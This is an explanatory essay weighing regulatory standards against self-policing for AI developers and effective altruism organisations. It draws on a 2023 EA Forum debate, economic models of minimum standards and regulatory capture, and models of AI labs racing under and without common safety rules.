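# Regulatory standards versus self-policing for safety and ethics in AI research and effective altruism organisations

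## The dispute over whether altruists need a regulator

Regulatory standards and self-policing are two ways of limiting the harm an organisation does to people who have no say in its work. A regulatory standard sets a minimum level of safety or conduct for every participant and penalises those who fall below it. Self-policing relies on participants' own care, promises and criticism of one another, with no outside body able to compel them. The choice affects companies that build artificial intelligence, researchers who study it, and effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. People in these fields often say they work for everyone's benefit. In May 2023, members of the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board, argued over whether people with that aim need a regulator.

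### The exchange of May 2023

In *What is effective altruism?* (2023), the philosopher Michael Plant compared the movement to a farmers' market. Charities and research groups are the stallholders, donors are shoppers looking for the best value, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the conferences and the forum where they meet. Plant drew the conclusion taught in introductory economics, that buyers and sellers should compete freely and whoever runs the market should be impartial. He wrote the post after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to the movement, and much of it is about how CEA is run.

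Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director, replied to Plant the same day. He pointed out that economists' proofs that free markets work well concern the welfare of the people who trade, and in this market the buyers are not the beneficiaries. A family that receives a bed net didn't buy it and can't switch to another charity. West saw no reason to expect competition among donors and charities to give that family's welfare the right weight. Another commenter, yefreitor, added that even perfect competition guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which is also true of a country whose king owns everything.

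Plant replied on 8 May that buying for others made no obvious difference, and then turned to externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Ordinary buyers and sellers ignore these effects, which gives governments a standard reason to intervene. Plant argued that effective altruists look for the actions with the best results, counting the effects on everybody, and so try to internalise every externality by treating it as a cost or benefit of their own. In this market, unlike all others, Plant therefore saw "no clear grounds" for intervening because of externalities.

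Dušan D. Nešić, a professor of finance and economics and director of operations at the AI safety organisation PIBBSS, disagreed three days later. Nešić wrote that counting on the participants to care "passes the buck", and argued that people who entered the market without caring about externalities would have better-looking numbers. Even careful people would miss some of their own side effects. An AI safety researcher, for example, probably wouldn't think to calculate the ecological footprint of a technical solution. A regulatory body could set standards, and sellers would then know what they needed to compete. Nešić offered the comment, written late at night, as an intuition pump and cited no data, but it is specific enough to test.

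### Three claims and a counterclaim

A restaurant fee illustrates the difference between self-policing and a minimum standard. A writer for Econlib, an economics website, noticed a "take-out container fee" on the bill at a pizza restaurant. The restaurant, not the city, had imposed it to discourage the use of containers that end up as litter or landfill. The litter is an externality because it affects neighbours who bought no pizza. The restaurant was policing itself by charging a fee that internalises part of that externality. A city rule requiring every takeaway to charge the fee or pay a fine would be a minimum standard.

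The **selection claim** is that, without such a rule, careless participants grow while careful ones shrink, because being careless improves the results that earn rewards. A pizzeria that pays no fee sells a cheaper dinner than the one across the street that pays it. Donors compare charities by results such as lives saved per dollar, and a charity that leaves out its harmful side effects will report a better figure than an equally good one that counts them.

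A funding scheme from within EA has the same weakness. In an impact market, investors back a project early, hold certificates in it, and sell them to altruistic funders if it turns out well. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 post on the EA Forum, pointed out that certificates in a project that did terrible harm are worth nothing, the same as certificates in a project that did nothing. If a project has a 10 per cent chance of doing good that funders will buy for $1 million, and a 90 per cent chance of doing equal harm, the world can expect to lose $800,000. But its certificates are worth about $100,000 at the start, because investors share in the good outcome and bear none of the harm from the bad one.

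One commenter on that post suggested that projects deposit money as collateral, which funders would destroy if they judged that the project had done harm. Another objected that traders would move to an exchange that required no deposit, but conceded after someone replied that charitable funders would not buy there. The selection claim depends on whether the people who hand out rewards can see carelessness and refuse to reward it. If they do, careful participants lose little. Plant's description of the EA market gives some reason to doubt that they can see it, since a donor does not see what happens after the donation, whereas a shopper can see that fruit is rotten.

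The **blind-spot claim** is that well-meaning people overlook the side effects of their actions on others. A pizzeria owner may think hard about boxes but never about the noise of delivery scooters. Critics of aid have made a similar complaint. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) discusses the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's reconstruction of Leif Wenar's case against effective altruism. One of the reconstruction's two parts concerns the negative externalities of our actions. Pettigrew replies that caution also does harm, because donors who retreated to giving close to home would abandon some of the people who suffer most.

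Good motives can fail even when people do look for side effects. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined *N* people, any one of whom can take some step alone, and each of whom wants to take it only if it serves the common good. The step has a true value *V*\*, which nobody knows. Each person estimates it with an independent random error, whose cumulative distribution function is *F*, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. When *V*\* is negative, one person acts wrongly with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). The probability that at least one of them does so is

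*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

If an action's true value is −1 and altruists' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a lone altruist wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four altruists, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent. Nobody in the model is selfish, and nobody's estimates are too optimistic on average, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

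Good motives therefore do not ensure good outcomes, but it does not follow that altruists need a regulator. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity that people can adopt themselves, by conferring, deferring to others, or requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. In a version of their model where true values vary around zero, the best threshold for action is 0.54 for each of two people and 1 for each of four. To apply the threshold, each person has to recognise the situation and guess how many others are in it. The calculation also assumes independent errors. If people share information and make the same mistakes, each additional person adds less risk.

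The **comparability claim** is that a common standard makes competitors easier to judge. Nešić argued that sellers benefit from knowing what they need in order to compete, but buyers benefit too. Without a common standard, a customer can hardly tell whether a pizzeria that adds a container fee does less harm than a neighbour that advertises green boxes. Nešić also expected charities to spend money on looking good to donors, at the expense of equally good charities that did not. A minimum standard only partly helps, because it separates those who pass from those who fail but doesn't distinguish among those who pass.

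Plant's counterclaim is that people who already aim at everyone's good need no rule about externalities. This is true only if those people are sincere, know what their spillovers are, and weigh them roughly as the people affected would. Some of Plant's own remarks fit poorly with this claim. Plant warns that effective altruists are not "moral saints", and that a person who is sure of the best way to help others has some moral reason to bend the rules to favour it. Plant even wanted CEA to behave like an "impartial regulator", though its job would be to keep competition between causes fair, not to protect outsiders.

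Evidence that altruists make mistakes does not by itself justify a regulator, because a regulator's staff make mistakes too. Jason, another commenter on Plant's post, thought that centrally controlled charities seldom serve their intended beneficiaries well. Jason added that anyone who rates EA's central staff above average should rate the rest of the movement just as highly. West asked for data supporting the low opinion of central control, but Jason's answer contained none.

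### From private conscience to law

Between an owner's conscience and a city ordinance lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who must follow it | What a violator faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conscience | Each participant | Only that participant | Guilt, perhaps criticism |
| Voluntary code | The participants who sign it | Signatories, for as long as they choose | Damage to reputation |
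| Industry self-regulation | The industry's own association | Members, who can usually leave | Expulsion or loss of a certificate |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, subject to a government agency's approval | Every firm in the industry | Fines or exclusion from the market |
| Law | A legislature or government agency | Everyone within its scope | Fines, court orders or prosecution |

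*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, describes forms of industry self-regulation ranging in strength from voluntary codes to organisations that audit their members and punish them by withholding certification or market access. The main problem it raises with the stronger forms is antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors.

The usual model for supervised self-regulation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The industry pays for it, but its authority comes from a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which "essentially farms out oversight", as Claims Journal (2026) put it. Membership is compulsory, and the SEC can veto FINRA's actions. Congress has used the same design for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing, according to the legal site Lawfare.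 The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a gradual shift of power in which the private body survives but the federal agency increasingly determines the rules.

In 2026 FINRA became the model for two rather different plans for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called on 14 July for a Frontier AI Standards Body under federal supervision. Three days later, news emerged that the White House was reviewing a plan also modelled on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount for the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, thought the idea better than direct government regulation. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI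 standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a change of course by companies that had first wanted federal oversight.

Such a body is industry self-regulation unless a statute backs it, whatever it is modelled on. AI companies already have a self-regulatory body in the Frontier Model Forum, which includes nearly every major developer and coordinates risk management among its members. According to an article in Lawfare, the forum lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. Some critics object even to self-regulation under government supervision. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) allows self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role, and a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

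### The participants and their possible regulators

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. National governments, supranational bodies such as the European Union, and American states can regulate them. Three states have taken first steps towards outside audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. AI researchers work at these companies and in universities and non-profit institutes. Few of them answer to a dedicated agency, but they do answer to employers, research funders, ethics boards, and the conferences and journals that decide what to publish.

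EA charities and funders answer to charity regulators, tax authorities and the courts. Within the movement, CEA can refuse someone a place at a conference, but it has no legal power over an independent charity. A large donor has more control because it can attach conditions to its grants, and Plant estimated that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had roughly 60 per cent of the movement's purchasing power. But the foundation is also a participant with causes of its own, so its conditions are still a form of self-policing. Some organisations belong to more than one group. PIBBSS, for example, runs research fellowships in AI safety, and Nešić has sought donations for it on the EA Forum.

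### What each kind of evidence can settle

Economic theory and models of AI races can show under what conditions careless competitors win, and under what conditions a rule backfires and leaves the final product less safe than no rule would. How often those conditions hold has to be observed. Laboratory experimenters can change one rule and keep everything else fixed, so they can test well whether selection and comparability are causes, though their volunteers play for small sums. Their experiments are less suited to testing blind spots, because the experimenter usually tells the players what the spillover is.

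Studies of other industries draw on actual accidents and inspections, and they can reveal harms that the firms had missed. But firms often choose whether to join a code, so a difference between members and non-members may reflect which firms joined rather than what the code did. Factory injury counts are also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. The record of AI companies is direct evidence of whether companies keep their promises under competition, but there are few such companies, and nobody can observe the same one under a different rule. Effective altruism itself is the closest test of Plant's counterclaim, because its participants profess the aim that the argument relies on. However, it offers even fewer cases, and the best-documented ones tend to be those that went wrong.

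## What economic theory says about careless competitors and minimum standards

An invented example shows the conditions the selection claim depends on. In it, donors fund organisations according to the good they can measure. With a given budget, a careful organisation produces 85 units of measured good and does no harm to outsiders. A careless one produces 100 units because it spends nothing on preventing harm, but it also does 40 units of harm that nobody measures, so its true value is 60.

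Each round, funding grows in proportion to measured results, so the ratio of careless money to careful money rises by a factor of 100/85, or about 1.18. If careless organisations start with 10 per cent of the funds, the ratio after *n* rounds is

(1/9) × (100/85)^*n*.

Careless organisations hold 48 per cent of the money after 13 rounds, more than half after 14, and 94 per cent after 30. Over the first 14 rounds the average measured result rises from 86.5 to about 93, while the average true value falls from 82.5 to 72. A donor who read only the annual reports would think the field was improving. The true value falls only because money moves to careless organisations, since every careful organisation stays careful. A smaller starting share delays this but doesn't prevent it. Careless organisations that start with 1 per cent of the money pass half in the 29th round.

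If a minimum standard requires everyone to take the care that careful organisations already take, at a cost of 15 units, the careless ones drop to 85, stop doing harm and lose their advantage. A stricter standard that costs 45 units and prevents no further harm leaves everyone at 55, which is worse than the 60 that a field of only careless organisations would produce.

If a standard costs between 15 and 40 units, whether it helps depends on the share of the funds that careless organisations already hold. A standard costing 20 units leaves everyone at 80. This is worse than the mixture at the start, which is worth 82.5, but better than the mixture from the fifth round, when careless organisations pass a fifth of the funds.

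The standard also has to deter. An organisation that ignores it saves 15 units, so one that cares only about its own results will comply when

chance of detection × penalty ≥ 15.

With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 150. That is more than the organisation produces from its whole budget, and it may be unable to pay. If a regulator can take at most 100, it has to catch at least 15 per cent of violators.

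### Quality that buyers cannot see

The best-known theory of how bad products displace good ones is Akerlof's (1970) paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Akerlof assumed that owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. In his numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p*, only owners whose cars' quality is below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. Buyers value that car at 3*p*/4, which is less than the price, so no cars are sold.

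A minimum standard can revive this market. If inspectors exclude the worst third of cars, those with quality below 2/3, the average quality of the rest is 4/3. Buyers will then pay 2 for a car, and every remaining owner will sell at that price. As long as buyers have enough money, trade produces about 89 per cent of the gains it would if buyers could see quality perfectly. A standard of 1.5 also revives the market, but it excludes three-quarters of the cars and recovers only 44 per cent of the gains.

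Akerlof also listed remedies that need no regulator. A guarantee puts the risk on the seller, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by going elsewhere. Both work because buyers eventually find out how good the product is. Donors often don't find out, and people harmed by a spillover aren't customers. Akerlof's used-car market also shrinks because buyers fear being cheated, which makes the problem visible, whereas a market that harms outsiders can thrive because its customers have no reason to leave.

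Even when buyers eventually learn a product's quality, competition can weaken a seller's reason to protect its reputation. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, modelled firms whose customers discover quality only after buying. Such a firm stays honest if it earns a premium that it would lose by cheating. Firms competing for market share can cut prices until the premium disappears, which removes their reason to stay honest. Kranton concluded that industry associations with the power to limit entry and punish members may be important for sustaining quality.

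### Whether competition wears down conscience

In the funding example, careful people never change. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) describes how they might. It treats ethical conduct as something business owners buy more of when they are richer. A firm that cuts its costs by employing children can lower its prices. Its competitors' incomes then fall, and so does the amount they are willing to spend on avoiding child labour. The firms that hold out longest may go out of business. Owners don't have to be unusually greedy for this to happen, and even one who dislikes child labour may end up using it.

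Two of Shleifer's other examples are closer to the situation of organisations that depend on funders. During the technology boom, companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money more cheaply, and young firms such as Amazon funded their operations by issuing shares. Universities, which are mostly non-profit, took up commercial sport and research because the income helped them compete for staff and students. In both cases, the pressure came from competition for resources, which charities and AI developers also face.

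Shleifer doubted that persuasion could do much to change a competitor's conduct unless the competitor had money to spare. Protesters can influence Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand, more easily than a subcontractor that barely covers its costs. He did not expect much from regulation either, especially where the state enforces its laws poorly. He was still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct. But that does little for people harmed in the meantime, or where the harm is irreversible.

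Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, disputed the central step. They considered suppliers who care about the consequences of what they sell, and customers who may prefer a less ethical supplier, as when a doctor who refuses to overprescribe opioids loses patients to one who will. When competition is stronger, such a supplier loses more customers by behaving well, but each lost customer is worth less because competition has cut the profit on every sale. Under fairly general conditions, these two effects cancel exactly.

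A little algebra shows why. Let *a* be the care a supplier takes over each unit and *p* its price. Let φ(*a*) be what that care costs the customer in inconvenience, *c*(*a*) what it costs the supplier, *W*(*a*) its value to outsiders, and α the weight the supplier gives to outsiders. Customers respond to the net price *q* = *p* + φ(*a*), and demand is *D*(*q*). In the simplest case, the supplier maximises

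*D*(*q*) × [*q* − φ(*a*) − *c*(*a*) + α*W*(*a*)].

For any net price, the supplier's best level of care maximises α*W*(*a*) − φ(*a*) − *c*(*a*). Demand doesn't appear in that expression, so the strength of competition doesn't affect how much care the supplier takes.

This result supports competition but doesn't show that suppliers take enough care, since a supplier with a small α will take little care in any market. The result also requires prices that can move freely. Dewatripont and Tirole found that it fails for non-profits, which must cover their costs and have no profit margin to give up, and for highly ethical firms that would lose money under strong competition. If customers reward unethical conduct, both end up copying their less ethical rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole recommend shielding them from intense competition by for-profit firms. Most EA organisations are non-profits, so this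 exception fits them better than the general result does, although they compete largely with one another.

### When a minimum standard helps

In the 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, Leland examined when a minimum standard improves outcomes in markets with Akerlof's problem. A standard helps in a number of cases, but it seldom gives the best possible result. It is most likely to help when buyers are sensitive to quality, higher prices drive few of them away, and sellers can provide quality cheaply. In the funding example, a standard that costs 15 units meets the last condition better than one that costs 45.

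Metzger, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, later retested the theory. He agreed that unseen quality generally produces a market for lemons, but found that a standard may or may not be desirable there. If suppliers' costs don't follow the pattern Leland assumed, quality need not be too low without a standard. To justify one, a regulator therefore needs to show more than that buyers are poorly informed.

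According to a summary of the model by Healthcare Economist, a health economics blog, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably do better than licensing. With certification, buyers can see who has met the standard and can still choose a cheaper seller who hasn't. This argument is good when the buyer bears the consequences, but much weaker for an externality, because a buyer who saves money by choosing an uncertified seller passes the harm on to somebody else.

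Leland also found that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high, because a demanding standard keeps newcomers out and lets members charge more. The more usual worry about self-regulation is that the rules will be too lax. Which problem is more likely depends on who bears the harm. Doctors gain from excluding quacks, who might otherwise take their patients, but an industry gains nothing directly from a strict rule about harm to strangers.

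An industry may also decline to set any standard. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, modelled sellers whose customers learn about quality through experience, and found that such sellers can have good reason to create and enforce a common standard. The incentive is weaker when members are numerous or costly to monitor. There are few frontier developers, which favours self-regulation, but the safety of their work is hard to check. There are far more EA charities, which weakens their incentive to self-regulate.

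A standard can also affect sellers who already exceed it. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that spend money up front to develop a better product and then compete on price. These firms prefer to differ in quality, because customers then have less reason to compare prices. When a standard forces the low-quality firm to improve, its product becomes a closer substitute for the better one. The high-quality firm improves too, to widen the gap again, but doesn't fully restore it. Price competition intensifies, prices fall relative to quality, and every consumer gains. Ronnen noted that the case for a standard is even stronger for safety products, whose use benefits other people.

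That result depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumed that firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, and found that even a mild standard lowers total welfare. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found in a version of this model that the higher-quality firm raises its quality by at most about 5 per cent of its rival's improvement. Consumers as a group gain, but firms lose more than consumers gain. Napel and Oldehaver added that a standard can also make it harder for firms to collude, in which case it may raise total welfare.

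Ronnen and Valletti both measure welfare as the total gains to buyers and sellers, leaving out everyone else. If a standard also prevents harm to outsiders, it could be worth having even where Valletti's result holds. Their disagreement therefore matters less when outsiders can be harmed than it does for ordinary consumer protection.

Most of this work assumes that firms obey the standard. *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability* (Chen and Serfes, 2011) drops that assumption. In its model, an inspector observes each firm's quality with random error and fines the firm in proportion to its apparent shortfall. Raising quality by one unit therefore cuts a firm's expected fine by the fine per unit times its chance of failing the inspection. The weaker firm usually improves somewhat but stops short of the standard. The better firm may have more to gain from extra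 quality, because a small margin above the standard greatly reduces its risk of failing through inspection error.

A strict standard can then widen the gap between the two firms, raise prices relative to quality and drive some customers out of the market. Chen and Serfes had nursing homes in mind, and noted that a third of those in California still broke the minimum staffing rules three years after they took effect. An inspector's errors thus change the number of violators and can also reverse the benefits that Ronnen found above the standard.

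### When winning becomes a better sign of merit

The comparability claim depends on competitors differing in skill. Suppose a charity that could produce 110 units of value gives up 15 to work carefully and reports 95. A less skilled charity takes no care and reports 100, but does 40 units of harm that it leaves out of its report. A donor who compares the reports will choose the second charity, although its true value is 60 and the first one's is 95. If both have to give up 15 units for care, they report 95 and 85, and the donor chooses correctly.

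This happens often if skill varies only moderately. If one careful and one careless charity draw their skill independently from the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 10 units, the careless charity reports the better result about 86 per cent of the time. The charity with the better report is actually better in only 18 per cent of these comparisons, so a donor would do better by choosing the one with the worse report. An enforced standard that removes the harm raises the figure to 100 per cent, because the reports then reflect only skill.

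The improvement depends on the standard covering the right harm. Suppose the rule covers only half of the harm, costs 7.5 units to obey, and leaves 20 units of harm that nobody has thought to measure. Careless organisations now report 92.5 but have a true value of 72.5. They still rank above careful ones and still take over, though they pass half the funds in the 26th round instead of the 14th. The rule reduces the harm they do but doesn't correct the ranking, and donors may even trust the ranking more if they think an organisation that has passed inspection does no harm.

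Nešić gives the example of an AI safety researcher who never considers the ecological footprint of a technical solution. A regulator could include the footprint in a standard, but only after somebody had noticed it and found a way to measure it. Regulators can look for harms across a whole field, which a single organisation has little reason to do, but they have no special ability to notice harms that everyone else has missed.

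Sellers who choose their own tests may give buyers too little information. *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, an article in the American Economic Review, analyses sellers who can pay for a test of their product and decide whether to disclose the result. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. A planner who raised the standard for passing could give buyers better information and reduce the money wasted on testing. Data would be needed to show whether audits and ratings have this effect in practice.

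### Donors, customers and staff who care

Careless organisations win in the funding example because donors ignore all 40 units of harm. If donors subtracted some of that harm from the reported result, the advantage would shrink, and it would disappear once they counted 15 of the 40 units, or three-eighths. The same threshold applies if some donors count all the harm and the rest count none. Careless organisations then lose their advantage once the donors who count harm control three-eighths of the money. Plant's counterclaim therefore doesn't require every donor to account for harm.

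However, it requires donors who can see the externalities. In the example, organisations that internalise them start with nine-tenths of the money and still lose out. Sincerity doesn't protect organisations if donors reward measured results and even a few competitors are careless.

Employees and investors can also help. Dewatripont and Tirole allow for workers who accept lower pay, and investors who accept lower returns, from a more ethical firm. If staff at careful organisations gave up 15 units of wages, care would cost those organisations nothing. Shleifer was sceptical that customers would help, at least in the short run, because most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. EA donors care more than shoe buyers about people they'll never meet, but they are further from the consequences of what they pay for.

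In *Information, competition, and the quality of charities*, Krasteva and Yildirim (2016) modelled charities competing for donations. In their model, informed giving raises quality but competition lowers it, and as the number of charities grows, the proportion that are scams approaches 100 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Krasteva and Yildirim (2015) found that too few donors inform themselves. One remedy is a charity evaluator that publishes its research free of charge, which needs no legal powers.

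*Healthy Competition*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that competition also helps because critics hold back when only one organisation works on a cause, for fear of damaging the cause. With two organisations, they can speak more freely and move their support to the better-behaved one. This is plausible for misconduct that insiders can observe, but competition offers less protection against harm that nobody is measuring, as in the funding example.

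The general theorems about free markets do not settle the matter for either side. The first welfare theorem guarantees only what yefreitor described, an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Under the second, a society can reach any such outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, which allows economists to combine free markets with a concern for the poor. But effective altruism is not a state and cannot redistribute in this way, as yefreitor also told Plant.

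The conditions of the theorems fail too. Yefreitor listed large funders with market power, poorly informed buyers, sellers who don't maximise profit, and many possible charitable projects that nobody offers. Yefreitor also listed an externality within the movement, since one organisation's scandal can damage the reputation of the others. Another commenter observed that prices in ordinary markets reflect what people want, but that donors have no equivalent way to learn what distant beneficiaries want.

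But intervening in an imperfect market may not improve it. Ben West made a related point against Plant's reforms, arguing that if a market already has one distortion, removing a different one might not help. Supporters of regulation therefore have to show that a particular standard, with its actual costs and enforcement, would do better than the imperfect market does.

### Whom a regulator serves and what it knows

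George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a problem economists call regulatory capture. A few firms with a great deal at stake can organise and lobby, while the many people who each lose a little have less reason to do so.

Regulatory capture can make a standard stricter or weaker. Suppose the paperwork for a rule takes 15 units of output whatever the organisation's size. That is 15 per cent of output for an organisation that produces 100 units, but only 1.5 per cent for one that produces 1,000. The large organisation may welcome the rule, and even lobby for a stricter one, because it burdens smaller rivals. An industry that prefers a weak rule can press for smaller penalties. If violators have a 10 per cent chance of being caught, cutting the fine from 150 units to 75 lowers the expected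 fine from 15 units to 7.5, which leaves them 7.5 units better off than those who comply.

Even an honest regulator has to learn what is dangerous, and the people who know often work for the firms. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, modelled a regulator deciding whether to approve a new technology that might do great harm, such as nuclear power or advanced AI. Firms know how good their versions are and can advise the regulator, but they can't prove what they say. Entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves, so they would recommend approving even a harmful technology, and the regulator can learn little from them.

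The firm that dominates the existing market has something to lose, which makes its advice more useful. But it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market as well. If *n* firms are equally likely to have the best version, it recommends approval in at most one case in *n*, or half the time with two firms and a tenth of the time with ten. More competition therefore improves the best available product but makes the regulator less likely to hear about it. A regulator concerned mainly with avoiding harm ends up approving almost nothing.

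Callander and Li illustrate this with FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant broadcaster, told American regulators that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The regulators imposed restrictions that delayed FM for more than a decade. Callander and Li's explanation requires only that a cautious regulator listened to the one firm whose interests partly matched its own, not that there was any corruption or capture.

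The model covers technologies whose effects are hard to reverse and impossible to test on a small scale. It doesn't apply where firms can show the regulator hard evidence, so a regulator with its own laboratory or access to independent tests would be in a better position. The model also concerns permission to sell a technology, whereas a minimum standard usually lets everyone who meets it keep operating. Still, a regulator choosing between a 15-unit and a 45-unit standard would need to know what each costs and how much harm it prevents, and firms would have reason to mislead it about both.

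### The conditions under which each side is right

Caring funders and regulators work on the same quantity, the advantage that carelessness brings. Let *c* be the cost of care, *h* the harm it prevents, *w* the share of that harm that funders notice and count, *d* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. Careless organisations have no advantage when

*wh* + *dF* ≥ *c*.

In the example, *c* is 15 and *h* is 40. Self-policing is enough if *w* is at least 3/8, and a regulator is enough without self-policing if *dF* is at least 15.

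| Who can detect the harm | Without a standard | With a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Funders, who count at least 15 of the 40 units | Careful organisations hold their ground or grow | Little changes if it costs 15 units, and a costlier one wastes resources |
| Inspectors, but not funders | Careless organisations take over | Outsiders gain if the expected penalty is at least 15, and the gain exceeds the cost if the standard costs less than 40 |
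| Neither | Careless organisations take over | Organisations pay for the rule and the harm continues |

Plant is right in the first case and Nešić in the second. In the third, neither good intentions nor a standard protects outsiders, so the most useful step is to find a way to measure the harm.

Many real cases will fall between the first two, with funders who notice some of the harm but not enough to remove careless organisations' advantage. If funders count a quarter of the harm, careless organisations lose 10 of their 15 units of advantage, and an expected penalty of 5 removes the rest. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to be 50 instead of 150.

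## Models of AI companies racing with and without common rules

The careless organisations in the funding example harm only other people. An AI company that neglects safety could cause a disaster that also ruins the company, so even a selfish owner has some reason to be careful. Models of AI races show when that reason is enough to make companies act safely without a rule.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures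 the enmity between teams.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams take every precaution if this comes to 1 or more. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take no risks at all and the figure for five drops to 60 per cent.

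In these terms, Plant counters that *e* is 0 among altruists. People who want the best outcome for everyone shouldn't mind who builds the AI, and teams that don't mind are perfectly safe in this model. But a team can have high enmity because it honestly believes that its rivals would use AI badly, and its good motives then give it a reason to take risks.

Disaster can become more likely when every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader then takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking. With two teams, and μ and *e* still at 1, this knowledge raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent.

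Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually compete by neglecting safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) thought this was most likely because customers, courts and regulators make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, expected each of these pressures to be weaker for AI. Users can't inspect a model, and even its developers struggle to predict its failures. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, have no single culprit, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. A company can also move abroad to escape a national rule. They believed many AI companies would prefer to be safer if their rivals did the same. However, their argument depends on there being at least a moderate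 advantage to coming first, and they acknowledged that latecomers sometimes do better.

### A prize for speed and a shared danger

Gan (2026) modelled such a race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers.

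In this model, delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which reduces the danger at every later stage, but it also means more months spent with AI that is already dangerous. The first effect is larger in Gan's main case. The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). *V* is larger when the labs are moving faster. They slow down until another month is no longer worth what they lose by waiting.

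Under a common rule, all three labs go at the same pace and arrive together, so delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership. The only cost of waiting is that the money comes later, and Gan sets this cost at *r* = 0.25 per cent a month. The labs do best as a group by slowing down until *V* = *r*.

A lab that decides for itself counts only the loss of its own business, a third of the total if a catastrophe destroys all three. It also has a better chance of winning the prize if it moves faster. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), so with Gan's κ of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

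Let *N* be the number of labs and π the prize's share of everything they stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half. By arriving a month earlier, a lab gains *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* and counts *V*/*N* of the added hazard. It stops slowing down when these are equal, which means when

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month, so a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least 33 times as much as the common rule would require.

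In the model, the racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the probability to about 6 per cent. If the labs also had to spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, the probability would fall to 4.1 per cent.

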